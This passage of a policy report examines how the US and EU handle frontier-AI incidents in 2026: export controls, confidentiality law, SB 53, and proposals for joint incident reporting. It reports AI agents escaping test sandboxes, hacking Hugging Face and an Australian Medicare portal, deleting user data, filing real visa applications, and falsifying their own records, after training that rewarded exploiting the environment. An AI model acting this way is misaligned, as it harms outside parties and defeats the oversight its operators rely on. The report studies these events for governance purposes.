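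Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

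Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual support, but it questions how the department applied the law. The June letter seemed to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule, which the administration had chosen not to enforce, covered a model's weights. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying code or technology.

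Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the department does not yet have this power. The government could argue that Congress sometimes confirms a power an agency already has, but the department's earlier opinions weaken that argument.

No court has settled whether the directive went beyond the export statute. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government in June, arguing that it had, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department can therefore try the same approach again, and the next company to receive such a directive will know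 little more about its legal position than Anthropic did.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic said its letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The European Commission, by contrast, needs a preliminary finding of a breach before it can issue an interim order.

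Export controls would be poorly suited to an incident during testing. They could bar a laboratory's foreign staff from working on a model, but the law does not let officials specify how to build a sandbox. The government could threaten controls to bargain for better testing, much as Anthropic made commitments after the June letter.

### The release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not think this should become the normal procedure. On 8 July the administration agreed to a wider launch, which took place the next day.

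The left-leaning Center for American Progress, where Conner works, argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June. Kessler's testimony is good evidence for this view. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

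The government never formally refused OpenAI permission, and OpenAI waited less than two weeks. This is the strongest counterargument, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product is unlikely to test whether a government request is optional.

Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous release, but they want Congress to define that power. The think tank proposes that any restriction be temporary, public and open to challenge in court, and possibly that Congress be able to overrule it. Without such limits, it warns, an administration could secretly favour companies it likes or demand changes to a model's output.

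The dates also show that a review before release can reveal little about testing. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the limited release. The administration agreed to the wider launch on 8 July. That same day, agents in an OpenAI test regained internet access, and the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, began three days later. Officials who examined the model's abilities and its safeguards for customers would have had no particular reason to inspect that test.

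### The federal response to the Hugging Face incident

The federal executive's first public reactions were cautious. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). The FBI, which Hugging Face had contacted, declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). This is normal for the FBI and does not show whether it opened an investigation.

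The White House completed its testing framework less than two weeks later, but the June order had already set that timetable. The Federal Trade Commission's reported probe of OpenAI and other developers is more relevant because the agency can demand documents, though it has no special power over AI tests. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has a defensive role. The June order tells it to strengthen federal systems and help operators of critical infrastructure get security tools.

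By late September, Trump had not moved towards tighter regulation. Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that Trump dismissed warnings of disaster and put American technological dominance over China first.

In June, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of what a user might do with one of them. Awkwardly, it has announced no comparable restriction over actual break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its defenders could correctly say that withdrawing a product would not have fixed a faulty test. But that would be an argument for giving an agency some power over testing, which the June order does not do.

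### What the restrictions meant for Europe

The June directive applied to all foreign users, including European companies and public bodies. American customers lost access too, but approved US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic was still "coordinating" with the US government over access for international partners.

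A hospital or electricity company in Europe could therefore face attackers with advanced AI while its American counterpart had the better defensive tool. The delay may have been short for some users, since ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September. But before its enforcement powers began in August, the AI Office had struggled to get access to Mythos.

A new US export control could conflict with the European Commission's power to demand access to a model. If the Commerce Department required a licence for foreign access, the developer might break US law by letting the Commission's evaluators use the model without one, and risk an EU fine by refusing them. The conflict would be clearer if the Commission asked for the model's weights, since handing over a copy looks much more like an ordinary export than letting evaluators query the model over the internet.

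Conner asks whether the secret framework also prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The June order mentions confidentiality and nondisclosure as conditions on the US government's own access, which suggests that they protect developers' secrets from officials. The framework could still prevent sharing with foreign governments, in which case bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, could lose early access to American models.

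Other countries have the same concern. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* connects the US system to AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use and govern AI without another state's permission. A Lawfare article argues that the US government cannot promise allies that it will never cut off their access, but can set clear rules for when it would. Such rules would help the Commission plan an evaluation, even if they gave it no veto over an American decision.

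### Federal bills and the override of state law

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a statute. Lawfare considers one bill, GAAIA, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but criticises how much state law it would override. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the risks. Anthropic has called for "strong regulation" that applies equally to all frontier developers, and in October Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress.

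A bill that covered only releases would still leave out testing, which is the main gap. To deal with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, an agency would need to learn about it promptly, obtain the agents' transcripts and the staff's messages, and have the power to stop further tests. The AI Kill Switch Act includes a shutdown power but exempts structured testing from its reporting duty.

The administration's main legislative aim has been to limit state regulation. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing his advisers to work with Congress on a national AI policy that would override state AI laws, with some exceptions (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The order also directs the US attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and ties some federal funding to states' AI legislation (Orrick, *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2025). The White House followed it in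 March 2026 with four pages of recommendations to Congress, according to the blogger treeofwoe's *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026).

An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. A court would have to find that the law violated the Constitution or conflicted with federal law, or Congress would have to override it. The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois therefore still stand.

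Developers have a reasonable case for a single national rule, since the states set different reporting deadlines and each requires the report to go to a different office. A federal agency could also act on an incident that crossed state borders, and it would be able to deal with the Commission more easily than 50 states could.

But these state laws are the only American statutes written to make frontier developers report incidents. If Congress overrode them before a federal agency had equivalent powers and enough staff, the government would know less about incidents than it does now. The wording of the override would also matter for California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies on general laws about unfair business practices and public nuisance. An override limited to state laws on frontier models might not affect that suit, while one that covered any state action over AI development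 could end it. Congress could avoid a gap in reporting by letting the state duties lapse only once federal ones had begun.

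## How incident information can pass between the US and the EU now

OpenAI separately informed the Trump administration and the European Commission of the Hugging Face incident, and no public evidence shows that either shared what it knew with the other. The Commission may share a company's confidential information with a foreign regulator only under a confidentiality arrangement, and it does not appear to have one with any US body. California's SB 53 lets officials send incident reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign authorities.

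### A report that starts in Brussels

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information it obtains in its work, including trade secrets and source code. The Commission must also protect national security and the conduct of investigations. These duties would apply, for example, if OpenAI filed a serious incident report with the AI Office that described its safeguards and the weak points in its network. The rules took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine model providers, so they already covered what OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission in July 2026.

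According to Recital 167 of the EU AI Act, the Act's confidentiality rules are meant to build trust between EU and national authorities. Only Article 78(5) covers foreign authorities. It lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries". The exchange must be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements, and the two sides must have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection.

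The phrase "regulatory authorities" fits the United States badly. CAISI works by agreement and is not a regulator. The Federal Trade Commission is clearly a regulator but has no special power over AI tests. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, so his office might qualify, but a Senate subcommittee would not. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has looser wording. It allows exchanges with "relevant authorities" abroad, according to the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, and these could easily include CISA. That clause does not apply until December 2027.

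Neither the Commission nor any US agency appears to have announced an arrangement under Article 78(5), although an unpublished one is possible. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote as if the two sides had yet to create one. They thought it would be worth the upfront cost, since the AI Office would soon hold information useful to public safety in the United States. The EU and the US already have similar arrangements in other fields. Since 2017, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to send EU regulators its full inspection reports on medicine factories, including trade secrets.

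Without an arrangement, the Commission can still share information that is not confidential. Article 78(4) preserves existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. The Commission could therefore probably alert CISA that AI agents were exploiting a flaw in widely used software, as long as it left out OpenAI's confidential information.

The Commission could also ask OpenAI for permission to share more. Companies in competition cases often sign waivers that let the Commission and the US Justice Department discuss their evidence. Article 78 does not mention waivers, but a company that has agreed to a disclosure would have little basis for complaining that the Commission revealed its trade secrets.

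A US agency that wanted OpenAI's transcripts from the Commission would need to ask fairly soon. The Commission must delete data once it no longer needs them for the purpose it collected them for, so it might no longer have the transcripts after a few years.

Article 78 restricts the authorities but not the company that supplied the information, so OpenAI is free to give California the same report it gave Brussels. Bonta could also demand a copy in his lawsuit. OpenAI might resist, because US federal courts in antitrust cases have sometimes refused to make companies hand over their correspondence with the Commission, out of respect for its investigations.

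### A report that starts in Sacramento

If an incident meets SB 53's definition and OpenAI reports it to Cal OES, the law allows Cal OES and the attorney general to pass the report to the California Legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They can do the same with reports from employees whom the law protects as whistleblowers. Before sharing a report, they must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity.

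The Commission is not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients. A lawyer could argue that the list does not forbid other transfers, but the more natural reading is that legislators meant it to be complete. It would be safer for Cal OES to send the report to a federal agency, which would then decide whether to send it to the Commission. SB 53 does not limit what the federal agency does with the report, but federal officials commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets without legal authority.

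The Commission could not obtain the report as a member of the public either, because section 22757.13 (text on Counsel Stack) exempts incident reports from California's public records law. It will be able to read the anonymised figures that Cal OES must produce each year from January 2027, but these may contain little about the events of 2026, because Cal OES did not consider even the attack on Hugging Face reportable.

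SB 53's list of recipients covers incident reports but not the summaries that large developers regularly send to Cal OES about the risks of using their models internally. The law limits access to those summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". Cal OES therefore has no express power to send them even to the federal government, although they are the documents most likely to reveal trouble before an attack.

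Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict the sharing of such summaries, using Illinois as their example. They argue that the federal government would take the lead on any threat to national security, so it makes little sense to keep the information inside a state agency. Illinois's reporting duties begin in January 2027, so its restrictions did not prevent any sharing in 2026.

California's most useful disclosure for the EU in 2026 came from Bonta's lawsuit, which made public OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control. That month, a Commission spokesperson said it wanted to know how many incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had had, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission can now compare OpenAI's answer with the count the company gave California.

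### Replacing California's report with a federal one

SB 53 allows a developer to follow a federal reporting standard in place of California's. Cal OES must first adopt a regulation designating the federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to California's standard or stricter than it, and must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk.

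A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares its intent to Cal OES. It then complies with California's reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Cal OES must revoke the federal document's designation if the document no longer meets the conditions for it.

Because the federal standard can be a guidance document, Cal OES could make a standard enforceable in California that is voluntary everywhere else. A large developer that chose to follow the guidance and then failed to report an incident could face a California penalty. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. If companies reported only to the federal government, the information would take one fewer step to reach the EU, but state officials might never see it.

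A developer that has reported an incident to the EU's AI Office must report it again in California if the incident meets the state's definition. Cal OES can designate only US federal documents as substitutes for SB 53's reporting rules, so the EU's Code of Practice does not qualify, even though it requires much more detailed reports than SB 53 does.

Cal OES seems to have had nothing it could designate in 2026. Congress has not passed a law on reporting AI incidents, and Mills reported in September that the White House's framework for frontier models contained no public standard for reporting them. A White House official said the administration was still working with industry on how to implement the framework. Even if the framework's unpublished text covered incidents, Cal OES could not easily show in a public regulation that a secret document was equivalent to SB 53.

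### International networks and frameworks

Several wider channels also connect the US and the EU, but none requires either a US authority or the Commission to tell the other about an incident.

| Channel | Participants | Legal force | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founding members: the EU and nine countries, including the US, the UK and France | None | Unclear whether members discussed the incidents |
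| OECD common framework for AI incidents | OECD countries, including the US and most EU members | None | Unclear whether any authority used it for the incidents |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting process | The G7 countries and the EU; companies that volunteer | None | Unclear whether OpenAI or Anthropic updated their answers after July |
| UK AI Security Institute's agreements with laboratories | The UK government, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers | Voluntary | Used to test GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5's safeguards |
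| CISA–ENISA working arrangement | The two cybersecurity agencies | Creates no legal obligations for the EU or its members | Unclear whether the agencies used it for the incidents |

The International Network, known until late 2025 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, works on test methods. Government testers compare their ways of evaluating models and run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on how AI agents handle sensitive information and cyber tasks. This work is relevant to the 2026 incidents, most of which began in badly isolated tests, but members have no duty to warn one another when a test goes wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Virkkunen called in the autumn for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Her call suggests that she found the existing contacts insufficient.

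The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents, so that officials in different countries can compare cases. The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which would cover many of the near misses that neither the EU nor California requires companies to report separately.

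In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) wrote that incident monitoring under the AI Act seeks to align with the OECD framework "wherever possible", but the guidance does not cover the kind of report OpenAI would file. A shared format would make reports easier to compare, but it would not give anyone permission to send them abroad.

The Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023, relies on a public questionnaire, hosted by the OECD, in which companies describe how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic took part when the questionnaire started in 2025. Their answers describe general policies, so an official in Brussels or Washington could check what OpenAI had promised but would not learn what its agents did in July. Virkkunen has said that the G7 is holding talks on AI safety, but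 these are diplomatic and separate from the questionnaire.

The UK AI Security Institute has much closer access to the models, which it tests under voluntary agreements with the companies, sometimes before release. When OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face incident, it cited the institute's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as evidence that such models could sustain long cyber operations. Arnold and Llerena regard the institute as a source of trusted expertise for US policymakers, and it has had a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart since 2024. But Britain, like the United States, is outside the EU, so the Commission would need a confidentiality arrangement with Britain too before giving the institute confidential information from OpenAI's reports.

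CAISI's agreements with developers also let information pass quickly, but mainly between CAISI and the company. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. CAISI had no duty to tell the AI Office about the flaws, even though ChatGPT had users in Europe.

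### Cyber agencies and the police

CISA and ENISA signed a working arrangement in December 2023 that covers training, sharing experience with cybersecurity laws, and sharing information about threats. It is well suited to warning about a software flaw that attackers are already exploiting, but it is a poor way to obtain OpenAI's transcripts or staff messages, because CISA would first need to get them from the company and then have authority to pass them on.

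In 2026, ENISA's known contacts about frontier models were with the companies. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined to discuss the cyber risks of its Mythos model with ENISA and members of the European Parliament because the invitation came at short notice. It later offered ENISA access to the model. OpenAI also offered the Commission access to a new model. ENISA's knowledge of American models therefore depended largely on how willing each developer was to cooperate.

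Police forces have older and better established channels. The United States has had agreements with Europol, the EU's police agency, since the early 2000s. The United States and most EU countries have also joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that commits them to help one another investigate computer crime. Hugging Face's report to the FBI could have led to requests through these channels.

The police route has two weaknesses for AI oversight. Evidence that one police force sends another usually comes with limits on its use, so the AI Office could not automatically use it to judge OpenAI's safety practices. The route also depends on a criminal investigation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and it was not clear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind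 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If prosecutors found no criminal intent, they would have little reason to ask their counterparts in Europe for help.

### Who knew about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's public statement of 21 July did not name any authority the company had informed. OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before the announcement, according to an anonymous source in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). Trump's top technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing by 23 July, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). The Commission had also received private notice. An official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic would send further information and that the Commission would then consider a more formal follow-up, according to Foo's *EU in talks with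 OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

| Authority | Who informed it | Whom it could lawfully inform |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Hugging Face, before OpenAI contacted the company | Other US agencies; European police, under existing agreements |
| White House | OpenAI, reportedly before 21 July | Federal agencies; foreign governments, but with legal limits on disclosing trade secrets |
| European Commission | OpenAI, before 21 July | EU national authorities; a US regulator, but confidential material only under an arrangement or perhaps with OpenAI's consent |
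| Cal OES | Nobody had to; unclear whether OpenAI did so voluntarily | If it received a critical safety incident report: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
| California attorney general | OpenAI, in reply to the subpoena of 30 September | The court and, through public filings, everyone else |
| Congress | OpenAI's public announcement; members then asked for more | Anyone, because committees can publish what they receive |

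In both the US and the EU, legislators were less well informed than the executive branch. On 31 July, the day the Commission official spoke to reporters, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman asking for a briefing on the attack. Members of the European Parliament had no advance notice either, and the confidentiality rules give the Commission a reason to be cautious about sharing information, even with other EU institutions.

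### When the company is the only link

According to the public record, OpenAI was the only link between the White House and the Commission on the Hugging Face incident. Each could act on its own, but neither could easily tell whether OpenAI had given the other the same account. If OpenAI had given both its mistaken July explanation of the attack, comparing the accounts would not have revealed the mistake.

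Authorities gain more from comparing information when a company has given them different amounts of detail. Hawley and Bonta both complained that OpenAI had withheld details. If the Commission has obtained fuller records, it may have the details the Americans lack, but Article 78 restricts what it can give them. California can now demand evidence from OpenAI in court, so it may also obtain details the Commission lacks.

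Australia had even less to rely on. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month before telling the government, by email to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. Australia was a founding member of the International Network and belongs to the OECD, but neither membership gave it a right to earlier notice.

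Google was also slow to disclose an incident. According to Fischer and Presta, its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test at an outside laboratory. Google disclosed this nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Outsiders sometimes informed US and EU officials about incidents when the governments lacked a channel for sharing the information themselves. When researchers and Reuters exposed the German wiki incident, officials in Washington and Brussels could read about it on the same day, but only because the agents had left their messages on a public website. By contrast, most of the records left by the agents that attacked Hugging Face were inside OpenAI.

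## Proposals for joint oversight of incidents, and what stands in their way

As of early December 2026, the United States and the European Union do not appear to have announced any joint arrangement for handling AI incidents. Both endorsed a general, non-binding declaration earlier in the year. The US and China were among 86 countries that used it to call for "safe, trustworthy, and robust" AI after a summit in New Delhi, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. The European Commission endorsed it for the EU.

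In the autumn the EU also sought cooperation with other partners. On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for international collaboration on testing frontier models (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026). Days later, the Commission and the leaders of 21 countries issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). About 30 countries had signed by 2 November, including Norway, Canada and South Africa, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Published accounts do not name the United States among the signatories. On 9 November, governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris pledged to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, *Finland’s AI Safety Push*, 2026), but it is unclear whether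 the US government took part.

Meanwhile, the United States worked on domestic incident reporting. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, although Congress has passed no law to enforce this. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for managing incidents during training and testing. None of these steps is known to give the European Commission a role.

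### Learning from incidents or punishing them

Governments need to decide what any joint system is for before they decide its form. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with established reporting, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and medicines. It distinguishes between systems that help an industry learn and systems that hold companies to account. Few systems do both well, because a company that expects a fine has good reason not to volunteer information. The paper suggests that governments with both aims may need separate systems.

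The best example of learning from incidents in these proposals is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers report problems to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. A voluntary scheme for frontier AI could fail even more easily, because there are only a handful of developers and one absence would leave a large gap.

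The distinction affects which American and European agencies should share information with each other. The AI Office receives reports and also investigates the companies that send them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has no power to punish anyone, so it is closer to NASA's position. CAISI and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could use one channel to share technical lessons, while the AI Office used another to exchange evidence of possible violations with an American enforcer. Using the same channel for both would probably discourage candour.

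Near misses belong mainly in the learning channel. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Near misses therefore provide far more evidence than disasters, but reports of them could also overwhelm a small office. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recommends starting with compulsory reports of narrowly defined, severe events and voluntary reports of the rest. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, would instead make near-miss reports compulsory. The Hugging Face case supports GovAI's proposal, because OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs in May and June but didn't recognise their importance. A voluntary system would have relied on the same staff to decide that the signs were worth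 reporting.

### A shared definition and form

The least ambitious proposal would leave each authority's powers unchanged and standardise what companies report. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot at a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. Participants would agree on categories of incident and the information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Wong wanted to include near misses that existing laws do not cover. The hosts, Finland and Norway, promised expert-level talks but set no timetable (EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026)).

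Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, asked the AI Office to publish a taxonomy of incidents by the end of the year, aligned with the OECD's reporting framework. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, described a standard form for flaws that outside researchers find, and a coordination centre that would send each report to every affected company. Sharing reports this way would help when several developers' models have the same weakness, but the proposal covers flaws, which may never have caused an incident.

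A common form would require little new law. The Commission could revise its template, and US agencies could recommend the same fields. A common definition would be harder, because the existing ones are in statutes. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) adds another definition. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the limits its operator set on the task. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company, and it excludes actions that an attacker caused, for example by hiding instructions in a web page the agent reads.

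The definitions classify the same events differently. The table applies them to four cases, including one that Anthropic disclosed in October. Its model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them.

| Event | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | US federal control incident | OECD category |
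|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Probably | No, according to state officials | Yes | Incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 enters a real company's database | Probably, if it held personal data | Probably not | Arguable, since the model had instructions to attack | Incident |
| Anthropic model files visa applications | Probably not | No | Yes | Hazard at most |
| OpenAI agents' message board and internet access, May–June | No | Probably not | Probably | Hazard |

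The OECD already applies its categories to news reports. Its incident monitor classified reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and databases as an incident causing economic or property harm (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). The monitor uses AI to generate explanations of its classifications from press coverage, so these explanations show that the categories are usable but cannot replace a developer's own records.

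Finance offers a tested way around the disagreement over definitions. In 2025 the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the largest economies, published a common format for reporting operational incidents such as cyberattacks and system failures. It standardises the information in initial, intermediate and final reports. Each country still decides which incidents banks must report and how quickly, and may adopt only part of the format. But the format depends on regulators that already supervise the same banks and can demand reports. The EU has such a regulator for frontier models, but the US federal government does not.

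A common form would have been a modest change for OpenAI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already describes its practices under both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, with one section covering how it detects, investigates and externally reports incidents. In July 2026 it could have sent Brussels and Washington the same report on Hugging Face, followed by the correction about its "pre-release model" and METR's later findings. Officials would have known that they were reading the same account, but they would not have learned anything OpenAI had left out.

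### Accepting the other side's report

Christoph wants regulators to agree on the "minimum contents" of evaluation reports, so that an official in another country can interpret a report and decide whether it is good enough. He expressly avoids full mutual recognition, a more ambitious design in which a company that reported to one authority would also satisfy the other.

Full recognition would require California to amend SB 53, which accepts only federal substitutes for its report. The October practices may be the first plausible substitute because they include notifying the government, but Cal OES would have to find them equivalent to state law. In the EU, the Commission could accept an American report as evidence that a provider had supplied the right information, but it could not drop the duty to report to the AI Office without a change to the AI Act.

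The Hugging Face incident shows why recognition would work better in one direction than the other. California officials found that the attack was not reportable, so the Commission would have had no compulsory Californian report to accept. If California had required a report of this kind of event and accepted the EU's form, it could have received the seven items that the Code of Practice requires. Recognition reduces paperwork only when both sides require a report of the same event.

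### Exchanging confidential reports

The next step would let authorities pass reports to each other. Arnold and Llerena support an arrangement between the US and the Commission, and Wong's pilot could develop into a wider version. Article 78 of the AI Act already allows the Commission to make such an arrangement. In the US, Congress would have to choose a federal agency to receive reports and give it clear authority to share trade secrets abroad. California would have to add foreign authorities to SB 53's list of recipients if it wanted to deal with the EU directly.

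In July, an exchange of information would mainly have let officials check that OpenAI had told both sides the same thing. It would have helped more in the autumn, when the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been. An agreement that covered California could have given the Commission the state's count before the lawsuit made it public.

### Investigating together

Incident reports contain only what a company knows and chooses to write down, so GovAI wants independent investigations of serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and checks that developers have fixed what went wrong. Its brief concerns separate American and European systems, but these measures could also support a joint inquiry. The Commission can already appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. Congress or a state would have to give American investigators comparable access,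 and both sides would have to agree that the access did not breach US export controls.

Air accident investigation is the most developed model for joint oversight of incidents. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the country where an accident happens responsible for investigating it. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, can each send a representative who has access to the evidence. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and courts and prosecutors deal with blame separately. Annex 13 also limits the release of cockpit recordings and witness statements. In the United States, a plaintiff cannot use the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as evidence in a claim for damages.

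Wei and Heim note that the NTSB has no regulatory power and lets outside parties join its investigations. Companies cooperate partly to get information about the accident. Frontier developers might value such information too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment when their proper tools failed. Any company that trains agents in a similar way would want to know this early.

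But aviation has several things that AI lacks. Most countries with large aviation industries have permanent investigators. Flight crews cannot easily rewrite a flight recorder, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own records. Airlines also need permission to fly to other countries, which gives governments leverage over them. And a crash has a location. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so if the affected servers were there too, a strict copy of Annex 13 would have given the EU no role in the investigation. An AI version would have to include authorities from places where affected customers live.

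A joint investigation would have changed the handling of the Hugging Face incident more than any exchange of reports would have. Investigators with legal access could have examined what METR's review left out, including the training runs in May and the decision to resume tests on 7 July. They could also have told other developers about the training problem as soon as they understood it, without waiting for OpenAI's report of 26 August.

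### An international body

The September call asked for mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a body could collect incident reports, send investigators or simply set standards, and these roles would need very different powers. The United Nations already has a forum for discussing the idea, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, the first meeting dedicated to AI governance for all UN members, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

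The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a useful precedent because it gives an international body a limited job. Governments adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. If an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety, the government concerned must immediately notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. The United States and Euratom, the EU's nuclear counterpart, have both joined the convention.

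The duty rests on governments, not on the companies that run the reactors. This works because governments license nuclear plants and normally know where they are and what they contain. Other countries can also detect a serious radioactive release, as when Swedish workers found fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union announced the accident. A cyberattack leaves no comparable sign of which company's model was responsible.

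An equivalent AI convention would have added little in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI told both the White House and the Commission before its announcement. It might have helped Australia, which OpenAI was slow to warn about the Medicare breach, but Washington could have warned Australia only if it had known about the breach itself. Without a federal duty on developers to report incidents, a treaty could still leave governments waiting for the company to tell them.

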